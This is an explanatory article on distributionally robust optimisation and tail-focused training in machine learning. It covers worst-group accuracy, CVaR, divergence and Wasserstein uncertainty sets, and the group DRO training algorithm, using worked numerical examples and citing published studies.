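# Distributionally robust and tail-focused training in machine learning: methods, use in industry and barriers to adoption

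## What does it mean to train for the worst case instead of the average?

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a machine-learning model to do as well as possible under the least favourable distribution of data in a chosen set, called the uncertainty set. Ordinary training instead minimises the model's average error over a collection of examples. Depending on what the developer puts in the uncertainty set, the least favourable case may be the group of people or images on which the model does worst, the hardest few per cent of examples, or a future in which the data have changed.

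### Loss, risk and the average

Every training method scores each prediction with a loss, a number that is larger for worse predictions. The simplest, zero-one loss, is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so its average is the error rate. Neural networks train on smoother losses, which also increase with the model's confidence in a wrong answer.

A hospital that trains a model on last year's patients draws its examples from a training distribution, in which each kind of patient has a certain frequency. The patients who arrive next year come from the test distribution. The hospital wants a low expected loss on next year's patients, a quantity that statisticians call the risk. It cannot compute the risk, because it has only a sample of patients and not the distribution behind them. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the formal name for ordinary training, puts the sample in the distribution's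 place. Given examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$ and a loss $\ell$, it picks the model $h$ that solves

$$\min_h \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(h; z_i).$$

If the training examples are drawn independently from the distribution the model will later face, a badly misleading sample is unlikely, and with enough data a low average loss in training is good evidence of a low average loss in testing. Holland and Tanabe (2021), in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*, call this the classical paradigm. A model's losses across cases form a distribution, and the mean is only one summary of it. They see no reason in principle, apart from convenience and precedent, to consider only the mean.

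### Two models, two winners

Suppose the data contain two groups, one with 95% of the cases and one with 5%, and a developer must choose between two trained models.

| | Accuracy, majority group (95%) | Accuracy, minority group (5%) | Average accuracy | Errors in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 97% | 50% | 94.65% | 285 + 250 = 535 |
| Model B | 94% | 85% | 93.55% | 570 + 75 = 645 |

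Model A has the higher average accuracy, but model B has the higher worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where a model does worst, by 85% to 50%. If the task is a yes-or-no question, model A may be doing no better than chance on the minority group, and its average of 94.65% doesn't show this. A group with 5% of the data can lower the average by at most 5 points, even if the model gets every example in it wrong.

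A may still be the better model, because it makes 110 fewer errors in every 10,000 cases. If every error does equal harm and future cases arrive in the same proportion of 95 to 5, then the average tracks total harm, and choosing B means accepting more of it. Holland and Tanabe trace the habit of averaging to expected utility theory, in which von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms must rank uncertain prospects by their expected utility. But that theorem supports averaging utilities, and a loss that counts every error as 1 is a poor measure of utility when some errors ruin people and others only annoy them.

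In this example, B does less total harm if an error in the minority group is more than about 1.63 times as harmful as an error in the majority group. If the minority's share rises from 5% to more than about 7.9% once the model is in use, B has the higher average accuracy. Duan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts*, compare the loss of average accuracy to an insurance premium. Here, B loses 1.1 points of average accuracy and gains 35 points of accuracy for the minority group.

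Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016), in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, also describe engineering reasons to prefer the average, then argue against them. Training on a large dataset uses small random batches. The gradient from a random batch (the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters) is on average correct for the average loss, but not for the maximum loss. Eliminating the last training errors may also not improve performance on new cases, and a single mislabelled example can make the maximum meaningless. They reply that when data mix typical scenarios with rare ones, a developer who wants high accuracy on both cannot rely on a low average. They show that, under certain conditions, a model that gets a few rare examples right will also perform well on new cases of the rare kind.

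### Birds and backgrounds

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard illustration with real images, a dataset called Waterbirds. Each image is a photographed bird cut out and pasted onto a picture of water or land. The model has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. Label and background together define four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

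The background therefore predicts the label in 95% of the training images, even though it has nothing to do with what makes a bird a waterbird. This is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in most of the training data but fails for some groups. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet50, a common image-recognition network, by ERM until it classified every training image correctly. Training accuracy was therefore 100% for all four groups, but on test images the network's average accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. A network trained to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces in which blond men are rare, showed a similar gap, with 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on its worst group.

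Suppose someone installs the bird classifier at an inland reserve where ducks spend the day on grass. The four groups are the same as in the training data, but their proportions are different, which is called a subpopulation shift. If accuracy within each group stays the same, overall accuracy moves towards that of whichever group has grown, but no mixture of these groups can push it below worst-group accuracy. Worst-group accuracy is therefore useful even when fairness between groups is not a concern, because a developer who doesn't know the mixture can use it as a lower bound on overall accuracy.

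*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) proves, for a simplified setting, that when a model minimises the average loss, raising the majority's share of the training data never shrinks the amount by which the minority's expected loss exceeds the majority's. In this setting, the two labels are equally common, and a misleading feature agrees with the label in every majority example and contradicts it in every minority example. If the majority's share is $\rho$, between one half and 1, the correlation between feature and label is $2\rho - 1$, or 0.9 at a 95% share. Intuitively, a larger $\rho$ gives the majority's loss more weight in the average, so the new optimum can only shift further in the majority's favour.

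*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists spurious correlation as one of four basic types of subpopulation shift. In attribute imbalance, some attributes, such as a particular background, are much rarer than others in the training data, and in class imbalance the same is true of labels. In attribute generalisation, the model meets an attribute that is absent from the training data. Real datasets mix these types, and the paper classifies Waterbirds as having all of them except attribute generalisation. The smallest group can be a tiny share of the data. In the version of CheXpert the paper uses, a collection of chest X-rays, it has 506 of 167,093 training images. Models also learn shortcuts from data other than images. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists infrequent words in text and clinical heuristics in medical data among the features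 that models have relied on.

### Four things called "the tail"

For a model to do well "in the tail" can mean at least four things, and a method that helps with one may not help with another.

**Small groups.** The 56 waterbirds on land share a trait that the developer can name. Group DRO addresses this kind of tail by minimising the highest group loss. A simpler method is to give rare groups more weight in the average loss. In their standard form, both methods need group labels, which record the group each training example belongs to.

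**High-loss examples.** Without group labels a developer can still sort the examples by loss and work on the top of the list. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases, so with 10,000 examples and α = 10% it is the average over the 1,000 highest losses. Training on CVaR concentrates effort on hard examples wherever they come from, including examples that are hard only because someone mislabelled them. It need not favour small groups. Models A and B make 535 and 645 errors in 10,000 cases, so under zero-one loss their CVaR at 10% is 0.535 and 0.645, and A wins again. (A smoother loss could reverse the order.)

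**The distribution can change after training.** Duan and colleagues describe a large American online retailer that trained a model to predict which new customers would not buy again within a year. The training data covered customers who first bought between January and September 2012. In October 2012 the company launched its first "buy one, get two free" promotion, and a year later it began using the model on customers who had joined after the launch. A neural network's ranking score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.729 to 0.676. The customers were different, and some patterns had also reversed. Large email discounts had been associated with customers who left, but were now associated with customers who stayed. Reweighting the groups in the training data cannot reproduce such a reversal if none of them shows it. The methods for this problem are DRO over a neighbourhood of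 distributions around the training data, and domain generalisation, which trains on several sources in the hope of doing well on an unseen one. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks, separates this problem from subpopulation shift. Its domain-generalisation tasks test a model on new sources, such as a hospital absent from the training data, and usually judge it by average error there. Its subpopulation tasks keep the training groups and usually judge a model by the highest error among them.

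Some failures are rare but severe, and may be absent from the data. Holland and Tanabe call them "black swan" events and list them among the things that a good average can hide. Zero-one loss scores a fatal error the same as a trivial one. Reweighting can't help when there are no examples to reweight, so the developer has to produce failing cases by simulation or deliberate search. Adversarial training, for example, alters existing inputs until the model gets them wrong, then trains on the altered inputs.

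These categories overlap. A waterbird on land is in a small group and often has a high loss. A landbird in front of a forest will often have a high loss too if someone has wrongly labelled it a waterbird, and it will count as a waterbird on land because its group depends on its label. Its loss and group are therefore not enough to identify the mistake.

### Measuring the tail and optimising for it

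A developer can pay attention to the tail without changing how the model trains. The mildest step is to report accuracy separately for each group, called disaggregated evaluation. A stronger step is to choose between trained models by worst-group accuracy, as in the choice of B over A, both of which might have been trained with ERM. Only DRO and related methods change the training objective. Duan and colleagues recommend reporting average and worst-case results together, and this advice applies equally to models trained in the ordinary way.

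Optimising for the tail in training does not guarantee good tail performance on new data. The bird classifier had perfect training accuracy on its worst group but misclassified four in ten new images from that group, so an objective based only on worst-group training accuracy would have had nothing left to improve. Worst-group accuracy is also hard to measure when the group is small. An accuracy of 60% on 56 images has a standard error of about 6.5 points, enough to hide many differences between methods. Sagawa and colleagues could avoid this because they made their own images and could add more of the rare combinations to the test set, but a hospital with few patients of some kind cannot do the same. Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy trades off against other measures, including worst-case precision (precision is the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct),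 so the ranking of methods can depend on the measure used.

### Where the idea came from

The worst-case rule is older than machine learning. In 1939 Abraham Wald, who laid the foundations of statistical decision theory, introduced a general loss function and called expected loss "risk". Under his minimax rule, a statistician chooses the decision with the lowest maximum risk across all the states of the world under consideration. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) trace the idea through operations research. They credit Herbert Scarf with pioneering DRO in 1958, in a study of how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. In 1973 Soyster dropped probabilities and guarded against the worst value an uncertain quantity could take within a set. Other researchers revived this approach, called robust optimisation,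 in the late 1990s after long neglect. It is overly cautious because it treats very unlikely values in the set exactly like likely ones, and this criticism led researchers to consider worst cases over distributions.

Finance developed much the same approach separately, with CVaR becoming a central measure of how bad a portfolio's bad outcomes are. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (2024) names a 2000 paper by Rockafellar and Uryasev as the landmark. CVaR is one of the coherent risk measures, which Artzner and colleagues defined by axioms in 1999. Kuhn and colleagues explain that, under a mild technical condition, every coherent risk measure equals a worst-case expected loss over some set of distributions, so minimising one is a form of DRO. In machine learning, Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler count the classifiers AdaBoost and the hard-margin support vector machine as early methods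 that aim to minimise the maximum loss. Work on DRO itself grew during the 2010s, after researchers began to build uncertainty sets as neighbourhoods of the observed data. When Sagawa and colleagues applied group DRO to large neural networks in 2019, they built the uncertainty set from groups that reflect correlations the developer already suspects, because training over a broad neighbourhood can prepare a model for distributions that nobody expects it to encounter.

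## How is the worst case defined mathematically?

DRO trains a model by solving the problem

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;z)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), $z$ is an example with its label, and $\ell(\theta;z)$ is the model's loss on that example. $Q$ is a distribution over examples, $\mathcal{U}$ is the uncertainty set, and $\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}$ is the average over examples, weighted by their probability under $Q$. $\hat P$ is the distribution that gives each of the $n$ training examples weight $1/n$. If $\mathcal{U}$ contains only $\hat P$, the formula reduces to ERM.

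The maximum comes after the choice of $\theta$, so each candidate model is evaluated on the distribution that is worst for it. Kuhn and colleagues call the inner maximisation "nature's subproblem", and a large part of their survey is about solving it. For several common uncertainty sets, the maximum equals the minimum of a simpler expression, called the dual. A distribution over images has infinitely many adjustable probabilities, but the dual adds only one or two variables, and a developer can minimise over these and $\theta$ together. The duals also show that some older techniques already solve DRO problems. *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2022) surveys these links, including those with risk aversion and regularisation.

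A developer who can assign a probability to each $Q$ could minimise the average expected loss instead of the maximum. Because expected loss is linear in $Q$, this average equals the expected loss under one blended distribution, so minimising it is just ERM on reweighted data. The maximum is for a developer who can't or won't assign those probabilities. Kuhn and colleagues connect it with ambiguity aversion and with Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, in which many people prefer betting on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls to betting on one with unknown proportions. This preference does not show that developers should train for the worst case, since the case for doing so depends on whether $\mathcal{U}$ contains the right distributions.

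Most of the sets below can be illustrated with a model that has ten training examples. Six have a loss of 0.1, two have 0.5, one has 1.4 and one has 4.0, so the mean loss is 0.70. A distribution over these examples is a list of ten weights $q_i$ that are at least 0 and sum to 1. If $\mathcal{U}$ allows every such list, the worst one puts all the weight on the example with the highest loss, and the objective is the maximum loss, 4.0.

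### Capping the weight of each example

A mild restriction is to limit how much any example's weight can grow. CVaR over the worst fraction $\alpha$ is the highest expected loss over all $Q$ that give each example at most $1/\alpha$ times its original weight. With ten equally weighted examples and $\alpha = 20\%$, the cap is five times 0.1, or 0.5. The worst $Q$ puts a weight of 0.5 on each of the two largest losses, 4.0 and 1.4, for an expected loss of 2.7.

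Any subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data satisfies the cap, so its average loss cannot exceed the CVaR. In the example, no two of the ten people or images have an average loss above 2.7. This makes CVaR attractive when nobody knows which groups matter.

The dual form is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big[(\ell-\eta)_+\big]\Big\},$$

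where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is a threshold below which losses contribute nothing. At $\eta=0$ the expression is five times the mean, 3.5. At $\eta=0.5$ only two losses exceed the threshold, by 0.9 and 3.5, and the expression is $0.5+5\times0.44=2.7$. It stays at 2.7 until $\eta=1.4$ and then rises again, to 3.0 at $\eta=2$. The minimum therefore occurs where $\eta$ separates the worst fifth of the examples from the rest, and the developer gets the CVaR by adjusting one extra number, without sorting the dataset.

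### Staying close to the training data

A cap treats a Q that triples the weight of one example the same as a Q that triples the weight of many. Divergences measure the total change instead. To define one, take a convex function $\phi$ with $\phi(1)=0$ and average it over the ratios of new weight to old:

$$D_\phi(Q,\hat P)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi(nq_i).$$

The uncertainty set is the ball of all $Q$ with $D_\phi(Q,\hat P)\le r$, where $r$ is the radius. Kuhn and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that the worst case over such a ball has the dual

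$$\min_{\eta,\;\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\eta+\lambda r+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\Big[\phi^*\Big(\frac{\ell-\eta}{\lambda}\Big)\Big]\Big\},\qquad \phi^*(t)=\max_s\{st-\phi(s)\}.$$

The variable $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of divergence. The dual adds only two scalar variables to the optimization, regardless of the dataset's size. CVaR belongs to the same family, because the dual becomes the CVaR formula when $\phi$ is 0 for ratios up to $1/\alpha$ and infinite above that.

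**Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.** With $\phi(s)=s\log s-s+1$, the divergence is $\sum_i q_i\log(nq_i)$. The best $\eta$ has a closed form, and writing $t$ for $1/\lambda$ leaves

$$\max_{\mathrm{KL}(Q,\hat P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\min_{t>0}\Big\{\frac rt+\frac1t\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{t\ell_i}\Big)\Big\}.$$

The second term is the tilted loss, also known as log-sum-exp. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, propose training on it directly, with the tilt $t$ fixed in advance. The tilted loss approaches the mean loss as $t$ goes to 0 and the maximum loss as $t$ goes to infinity. Researchers in finance and decision theory used the same quantity long before. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) identifies the population version of the tilted loss with the entropic risk function, which it traces to a 1972 paper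 by Howard and Matheson.

Fixing $t$ replaces the hard limit on divergence with a charge. As *Quantum Tilted Loss in Variational Optimization* (2026) explains, entropic risk is a worst-case expected loss in a KL-regularised neighbourhood, which for a sample means

$$\frac1t\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{t\ell_i}\Big)=\max_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\frac1t\,\mathrm{KL}(Q,\hat P)\Big\}.$$

The worst $Q$ gives each example a weight proportional to $e^{t\ell_i}$. At $t=1$ in the ten-loss example, the loss of 4.0 gets 80% of the weight, the loss of 1.4 gets 6%, and the other eight share 14%. The expected loss under these weights is 3.30, and subtracting the divergence of 1.38 gives the tilted loss of about 1.93. A developer who wants to bound the expected loss for every $Q$ within a KL radius of 1.38 must use 3.30, because the tilted loss has the divergence subtracted.

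**Chi-square divergence.** With $\phi(s)=(s-1)^2$, the divergence is the average squared change in relative weight, $\frac1n\sum_i(nq_i-1)^2$. For a small enough radius the worst case is

$$\mathrm{mean}(\ell)+\sqrt r\cdot\mathrm{SD}(\ell),$$

where SD is the standard deviation of the training losses. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, derive this from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with a differently scaled radius. The worst $Q$ raises each example's weight in proportion to how far its loss lies above the mean, and lowers it in the same way below the mean. The formula is exact as long as no weight would have to be negative, and it overstates the worst case after that. The ten losses have a standard deviation of 1.17, so at $r=1$ the worst case is 1.87. The largest loss then has 38% of the weight and each loss of 0.1 has just under 5%. The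 formula holds up to a radius of about 3.8.

A developer could skip the uncertainty set and add the standard deviation of the loss to the objective. Duchi and Namkoong object that the sum is generally not convex, even when the loss is. A convex function has no local minima except global ones, so an algorithm can't get stuck in a bad one. When the loss is convex, the worst case over a ball is a maximum of convex functions of $\theta$, and therefore convex. This advantage applies to linear models and similar ones, but not to neural networks, whose loss isn't convex. In any model, though, a large enough penalty on the standard deviation rewards doing worse on easy examples, since that also narrows the spread. The chi-square ball never does this, because no $Q$ can have a negative weight.

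The dual gives the exact value at every radius:

$$\min_\eta\Big\{\eta+\sqrt{1+r}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\big]}\Big\}.$$

It resembles the formula for CVaR, but with the excesses squared. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) treats both kinds of objective together, using the fact that the worst-case weights behind CVaR have a chi-square divergence of at most $1/\alpha$. In the example, the bound is 5 and the actual divergence is 4. A chi-square ball of radius 4 therefore includes every distribution that CVaR at 20% covers, as well as others, and its worst case is higher, at 3.03 compared with 2.7.

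### Moving the examples

A Wasserstein ball allows the training examples themselves to change, whereas the sets described so far change only how often each example occurs. Kuhn and colleagues compare two distributions to piles of sand. The 1-Wasserstein distance $W_1(Q,\hat P)$ is the smallest average distance the sand must move to turn one pile into the other. A ball of radius 0.1 therefore contains a distribution in which every example has moved by 0.1, and also one in which a tenth of the examples have moved by 1 and the rest have stayed put.

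Its dual has a single extra variable, the price of distance $\gamma$:

$$\max_{W_1(Q,\hat P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\min_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma r+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{z'}\big[\ell(\theta;z')-\gamma\,d(z_i,z')\big]\Big\}.$$

The worst case moves each example $z_i$ to the point $z'$ that maximizes the loss minus a penalty for the move. Adversarial training does a similar search.

There is also a simple upper bound. Let $\mathrm{Lip}(\ell)$ be the most that the loss can change per unit of distance between examples. Then the worst case is at most

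$$\mathrm{mean}(\ell)+r\cdot\mathrm{Lip}(\ell),$$

and it equals this when the loss is convex and examples may move anywhere in the space. Kuhn and colleagues report that the bound is also exact for logistic regression, the standard linear classifier. If only the inputs can move and the labels stay fixed, the steepness of a logistic loss is the length of the model's weight vector. So the robust problem is to minimise the average loss plus $r$ times that length. Statisticians have long added penalties of this kind, called regularisation, to keep a model from fitting noise. The Wasserstein view gives the size of the penalty a meaning, as the distance that the data may move.

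A Wasserstein worst case depends on how steeply the loss changes between examples, as well as on the ten losses themselves. If the loss can change by at most 2 per unit of distance and the radius is 0.1, the bound is 0.90. Steepness is easy to compute for a linear model but not in general. Kuhn and colleagues note that computing it is NP-hard even for some convex losses, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. For Wasserstein distances that weight long moves more than proportionally (those with exponent $p>1$), the penalty for a small radius is approximately $r$ times an average of the loss's gradient with respect to the inputs. This average is taken only at the training examples, so the penalty doesn't capture how steep the model is where there are no data.

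### Mixtures of known groups

Suppose each example belongs to one of $G$ groups, and $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$. The uncertainty set for group DRO contains every mixture:

$$\mathcal U=\Big\{\sum_{g=1}^G w_gP_g:\;w_g\ge0,\;\sum_g w_g=1\Big\}.$$

When the data is a mixture of groups, a model with parameters $\theta$ has expected loss $\sum_g w_gL_g(\theta)$, where $w_g$ is the proportion of the data in group $g$ and $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss in that group. No mixture can have a higher expected loss than the worst group alone, so minimizing the worst case over all mixtures means solving $\min_\theta\max_gL_g(\theta)$. This objective protects against any subpopulation shift, meaning a change in the proportions of these groups.

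The choice of groups affects the worst case in group DRO much as a radius does in definitions that have one. If the ten examples are split into the eight with the lowest losses and the two with the highest, the group averages are 0.2 and 2.7, and group DRO gives the same worst case as CVaR, 2.7. If they are instead split into two groups of five, one with losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 4.0 and the other with 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.4, the averages are 0.96 and 0.44. The worst case is then 0.96, about a third as large, although the ten losses are the same.

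A developer can also restrict which mixtures count towards the worst case. In the earlier comparison of two models, the worst-case error over all mixtures is 50% for model A and 15% for model B. If the developer is confident that the minority's share will stay below 10%, the worst-case errors are 7.7% and 6.9%, so B is still better, but only slightly. Li and colleagues instead apply the tilted loss to group averages. Increasing the tilt moves the objective smoothly from the overall average to the worst group.

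### When the largest loss is a mistake

A loss of 4.0 may mean that the model fails on a rare kind of case or that the example has the wrong label. For each objective, the table gives its value on the ten losses, the weight its worst-case distribution puts on the loss of 4.0, and its value after the developer finds that the label is wrong and removes the example.

| Objective | Ten losses | Weight on the 4.0 | After removal |
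|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.70 | 10% | 0.33 |
| Worse of two groups of five | 0.96 | 20% | 0.44 |
| Chi-square ball, radius 1 | 1.87 | 38% | 0.74 |
| Tilted loss, $t=1$ | 1.93 | 80% | 0.44 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 2.70 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Maximum | 4.00 | 100% | 1.40 |

(After removal, the worst 20% of nine examples is 1.8 examples, so CVaR counts the loss of 1.4 in full and 0.8 of a loss of 0.5.)

The weights matter more for training than the values do. Li and colleagues show that the gradient of the tilted loss is the average of the examples' own gradients, weighted by these same weights. At $t=1$, four fifths of the weight in each update goes to fitting a wrong label. CVaR has a higher value than the tilted loss, but it gives the mistake less influence because it caps each example's weight. The tilted loss's exponential weights have no such cap. If the wrong label had produced a loss of 8,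 it would have had more than 99% of the weight under the tilted loss, and still 50% under CVaR.

Group DRO averages the mistake's loss with the others in its group, which limits its effect only if the group is large. In the split into two groups of five, removing the bad example lowers its group's average loss from 0.96 to 0.2, which makes the other group, at 0.44, the worst. Training with the bad example therefore favours the wrong group. Li and colleagues' framework also allows a negative tilt, which reduces the weight of high losses. This helps when those losses come from errors, but does harm when they come from the rare cases that the developer cares about.

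### How large should the set be?

Enlarging an uncertainty set never lowers the worst-case loss. In the ten-loss example, the worst case reaches the maximum loss of 4.0 when $\alpha$ falls to 10% for CVaR, when the radius reaches 9 for the chi-square ball, and when the radius reaches $\log 10$ (about 2.30) for the KL ball. From there on, the objective depends only on the example with the largest loss.

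Suppose a second model has a loss of 0.9 on all ten examples, so its mean, CVaR, tilted loss and maximum are all 0.9. The first model has a lower mean, 0.70, but the second has a lower CVaR for any $\alpha$ below 75% and a lower worst-case loss over the chi-square ball for any radius above 0.03. Even a small amount of caution therefore reverses the choice. If the loss of 4.0 came from a labelling mistake, though, the second model's mean loss on the correctly labelled examples is nearly three times as high, 0.90 against 0.33, and the developer has given up a good deal of accuracy to guard against an error in the data.

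Li and colleagues prove the general trade-off for a class of models that includes linear and logistic regression. As the tilt increases, the best model's maximum training loss never rises and its average training loss never falls. Kuhn and colleagues describe a result by Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal on investors who choose a portfolio for the worst case in a Wasserstein ball of possible return distributions. As the ball's radius goes to infinity, the investors' best choice is to ignore past returns and put equal money into every asset.

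There are two separate reasons to want a ball around the data, and they call for different radii. One is that the sample is finite. Duchi and Namkoong address this with a radius that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, which adds a margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}{n}}$$

to the mean loss, where $\rho$ sets the desired confidence. With $\rho=3$ and the variance of the ten losses, the margin is 0.90 for ten examples, 0.09 for a thousand and 0.009 for a hundred thousand. They prove that, with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially as $\rho$ grows, the trained model's true risk is no more than its robust training loss plus a term of order $\rho/n$. In their classification experiments the method improved accuracy on rare classes at a small cost on common ones. They also identify cases where it loses to ERM, such as classical estimation problems in which the statistical model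 is correct, because the margin introduces a bias.

The other reason is that the world may change after training. A radius of order $1/n$ is useless for this because it shrinks as the dataset grows, while a shift in who visits a hospital doesn't get smaller when the hospital collects more records. The training data can't determine the right radius, so the developer has to base it on something else, such as how much the data changed in previous years.

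One way to choose the radius is to specify a shift the developer fears and measure it. If a group's share rises from 5% to 20% and nothing else changes, the chi-square divergence is 0.47. But a chi-square ball of radius 0.47 also contains the distribution left after discarding the easiest 32% of examples, regardless of group. For a typical model, that distribution could be much worse than the shift the developer had in mind, and training would prepare for it instead. A set of group mixtures with the group's share limited to 20% contains the feared shift and very little else, which is a good argument for using group labels where they exist.

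### What lies outside the set

The guarantee behind DRO is that a model's expected loss on any distribution in $\mathcal U$ is at most its maximum expected loss over $\mathcal U$. This follows from the definition of a maximum and holds for any model, regardless of how it was trained. The guarantee gives no bound for distributions outside $\mathcal U$. A model trained on mixtures of bird and background groups may still fail on photographs from a worse camera, because the camera changes the images within every group.

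KL and chi-square balls around the sample exclude far more than this. Suppose $Q$ gives some probability to an image that isn't in the training set. The ratio of new weight to old is then infinite, and so is the divergence, because for both choices $\phi$ grows faster than its argument. Kuhn and colleagues state that, for every such $\phi$, all distributions in the ball must give zero probability to anything that has zero probability in the reference distribution. The developer of the bird classifier can therefore increase the weight of the 56 waterbirds on land, but can't represent a waterbird on snow, however large the radius. CVaR has the same limit because it caps the new weight at $1/\alpha$ times the old weight, which is zero for any image outside the training set.

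Strictly, the ball excludes even ordinary new data. Next year's photographs will differ from this year's in at least a few pixels, so their distribution is infinitely far from the sample in KL divergence, even without any shift. Because the true distribution is outside the ball, Duchi and Namkoong's guarantee for new data relies on a separate statistical argument, which assumes that training examples and future examples are independent draws from the same distribution. Theorists who want to cover a shift can put the ball around the distribution that the sample was drawn from. That ball includes any reweighting of images that could have appeared in training, but it excludes images that had no chance of appearing, such as scans from a machine that the hospital hadn't bought yet.

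Some divergences, such as total variation, stay finite when $Q$ includes new inputs. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. A ball of radius 0.1 allows a tenth of the probability to move anywhere, so the worst case depends on the highest loss the model could have on any input, including random noise. A Wasserstein ball also allows new inputs, but it limits how much probability can move to them according to their distance from the old ones. The worst case then depends on how distance is measured. If images are compared pixel by pixel, a slightly blurred picture of a gull is close to the original, while a picture of the same gull on a different background may be further away than a picture of another species.

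### Uncertainty within each group

Group DRO takes each group's distribution as known, although the developer may have only a few dozen examples from it and the group may itself change. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, put a Wasserstein ball around each group:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{w}\;\sum_{g=1}^G w_g\max_{W_1(Q_g,\hat P_g)\le\epsilon_g}\mathbb{E}_{Q_g}[\ell].$$

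Here $\hat P_g$ is the sample from group $g$ and $\epsilon_g$ is its radius. The outer maximum again picks a single group, but it now compares the groups by their worst cases. If every $\epsilon_g$ is 0, this is group DRO, and if there is only one group, it is ordinary Wasserstein DRO. A small group could have a larger radius because it has less data.

The idea was tested on Adult, a dataset of 47,621 people on which a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. Race and income together defined six groups, the smallest with 501 people. The training data had equal numbers at each level of education, while the test data kept the natural proportions. The mix of people inside each group therefore differed between the two, so no mixture of the six training groups could reproduce the test data. Over ten runs, worst-group accuracy was 8% for ERM, 3% for Wasserstein DRO without groups,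 56% for group DRO and 61% for the combined method. The paper's explanation for the 3% is that large groups still dominate a single ball around the whole dataset. Average accuracy, with each group counting equally, was 70% for group DRO and 71% for the combined method.

Most of the improvement over ERM came from using groups at all. The further 5-point gain is about the size of the variation between runs, which Konti and colleagues report as 4 points for group DRO and 6 for their own method. In a second experiment, they varied the balance of high and low education in the test data from 90–10 to 10–90. Their method's advantage was larger there, with worst-group accuracy of 60–63% against 40–45%, but they showed each method at its best penalty setting, and group DRO has no such setting.

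The experiments also don't use the radii in the formula. The researchers know of no tractable dual for neural networks, so they replace each $\epsilon_g$ with a common penalty $\gamma$ on distance and use gradient steps to search for bad examples. The penalty that worked best in the first experiment was 0.0001, which barely discourages movement. Stopping after 100 steps therefore probably limited how far the examples moved. The researchers acknowledge that $\gamma$ has no physical meaning comparable to a radius, so a developer who trains this way can't say in advance which changes within a group the model is prepared for.

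## How is a model trained against a worst case, and what makes it unstable?

DRO involves two searches at once, one for good parameters and one for the distribution on which those parameters do worst. On a small dataset, a developer can do the second search exactly. In each round, the developer computes the loss on every example, finds the worst distribution in the uncertainty set and adjusts the parameters slightly. With a million examples, each adjustment requires a million gradients. Ordinary training avoids this by using a random batch of perhaps a few hundred examples per step. Worst-case training can also use batches, but the developer must then estimate the worst case from those few hundred examples, and errors in this estimate cause much of the instability.

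### One step of group DRO

The standard algorithm for group DRO comes from Sagawa and colleagues. It keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group. The weights add up to 1 and usually start equal. In its batch form, each step has five parts:

1. Draw a batch with examples from every group.
2. Compute each group's average loss $L_g$ in the batch.
3. Multiply each weight by $\exp(\eta L_g)$, where $\eta$ is now the step size for the weights and not the CVaR threshold.
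4. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce $\sum_g q_gL_g$, using the new weights.

With three groups and $\eta=0.5$, one update looks like this:

| Group | Loss | Old weight | exp(0.5 × loss) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.33 | 1.11 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.28 | 0.28 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.33 | 2.12 | 0.47 |

Group C now has nearly twice the weight of group A. The weighted loss is 0.90, between the plain average of 0.73 and the maximum of 1.5, so one step goes only part of the way to the worst case. If the losses stayed the same, C's weight would be 0.61 after two steps and 0.99 after ten. Normally, though, C's loss falls as training concentrates on it, and once another group has a higher loss, weight starts to shift to that group.

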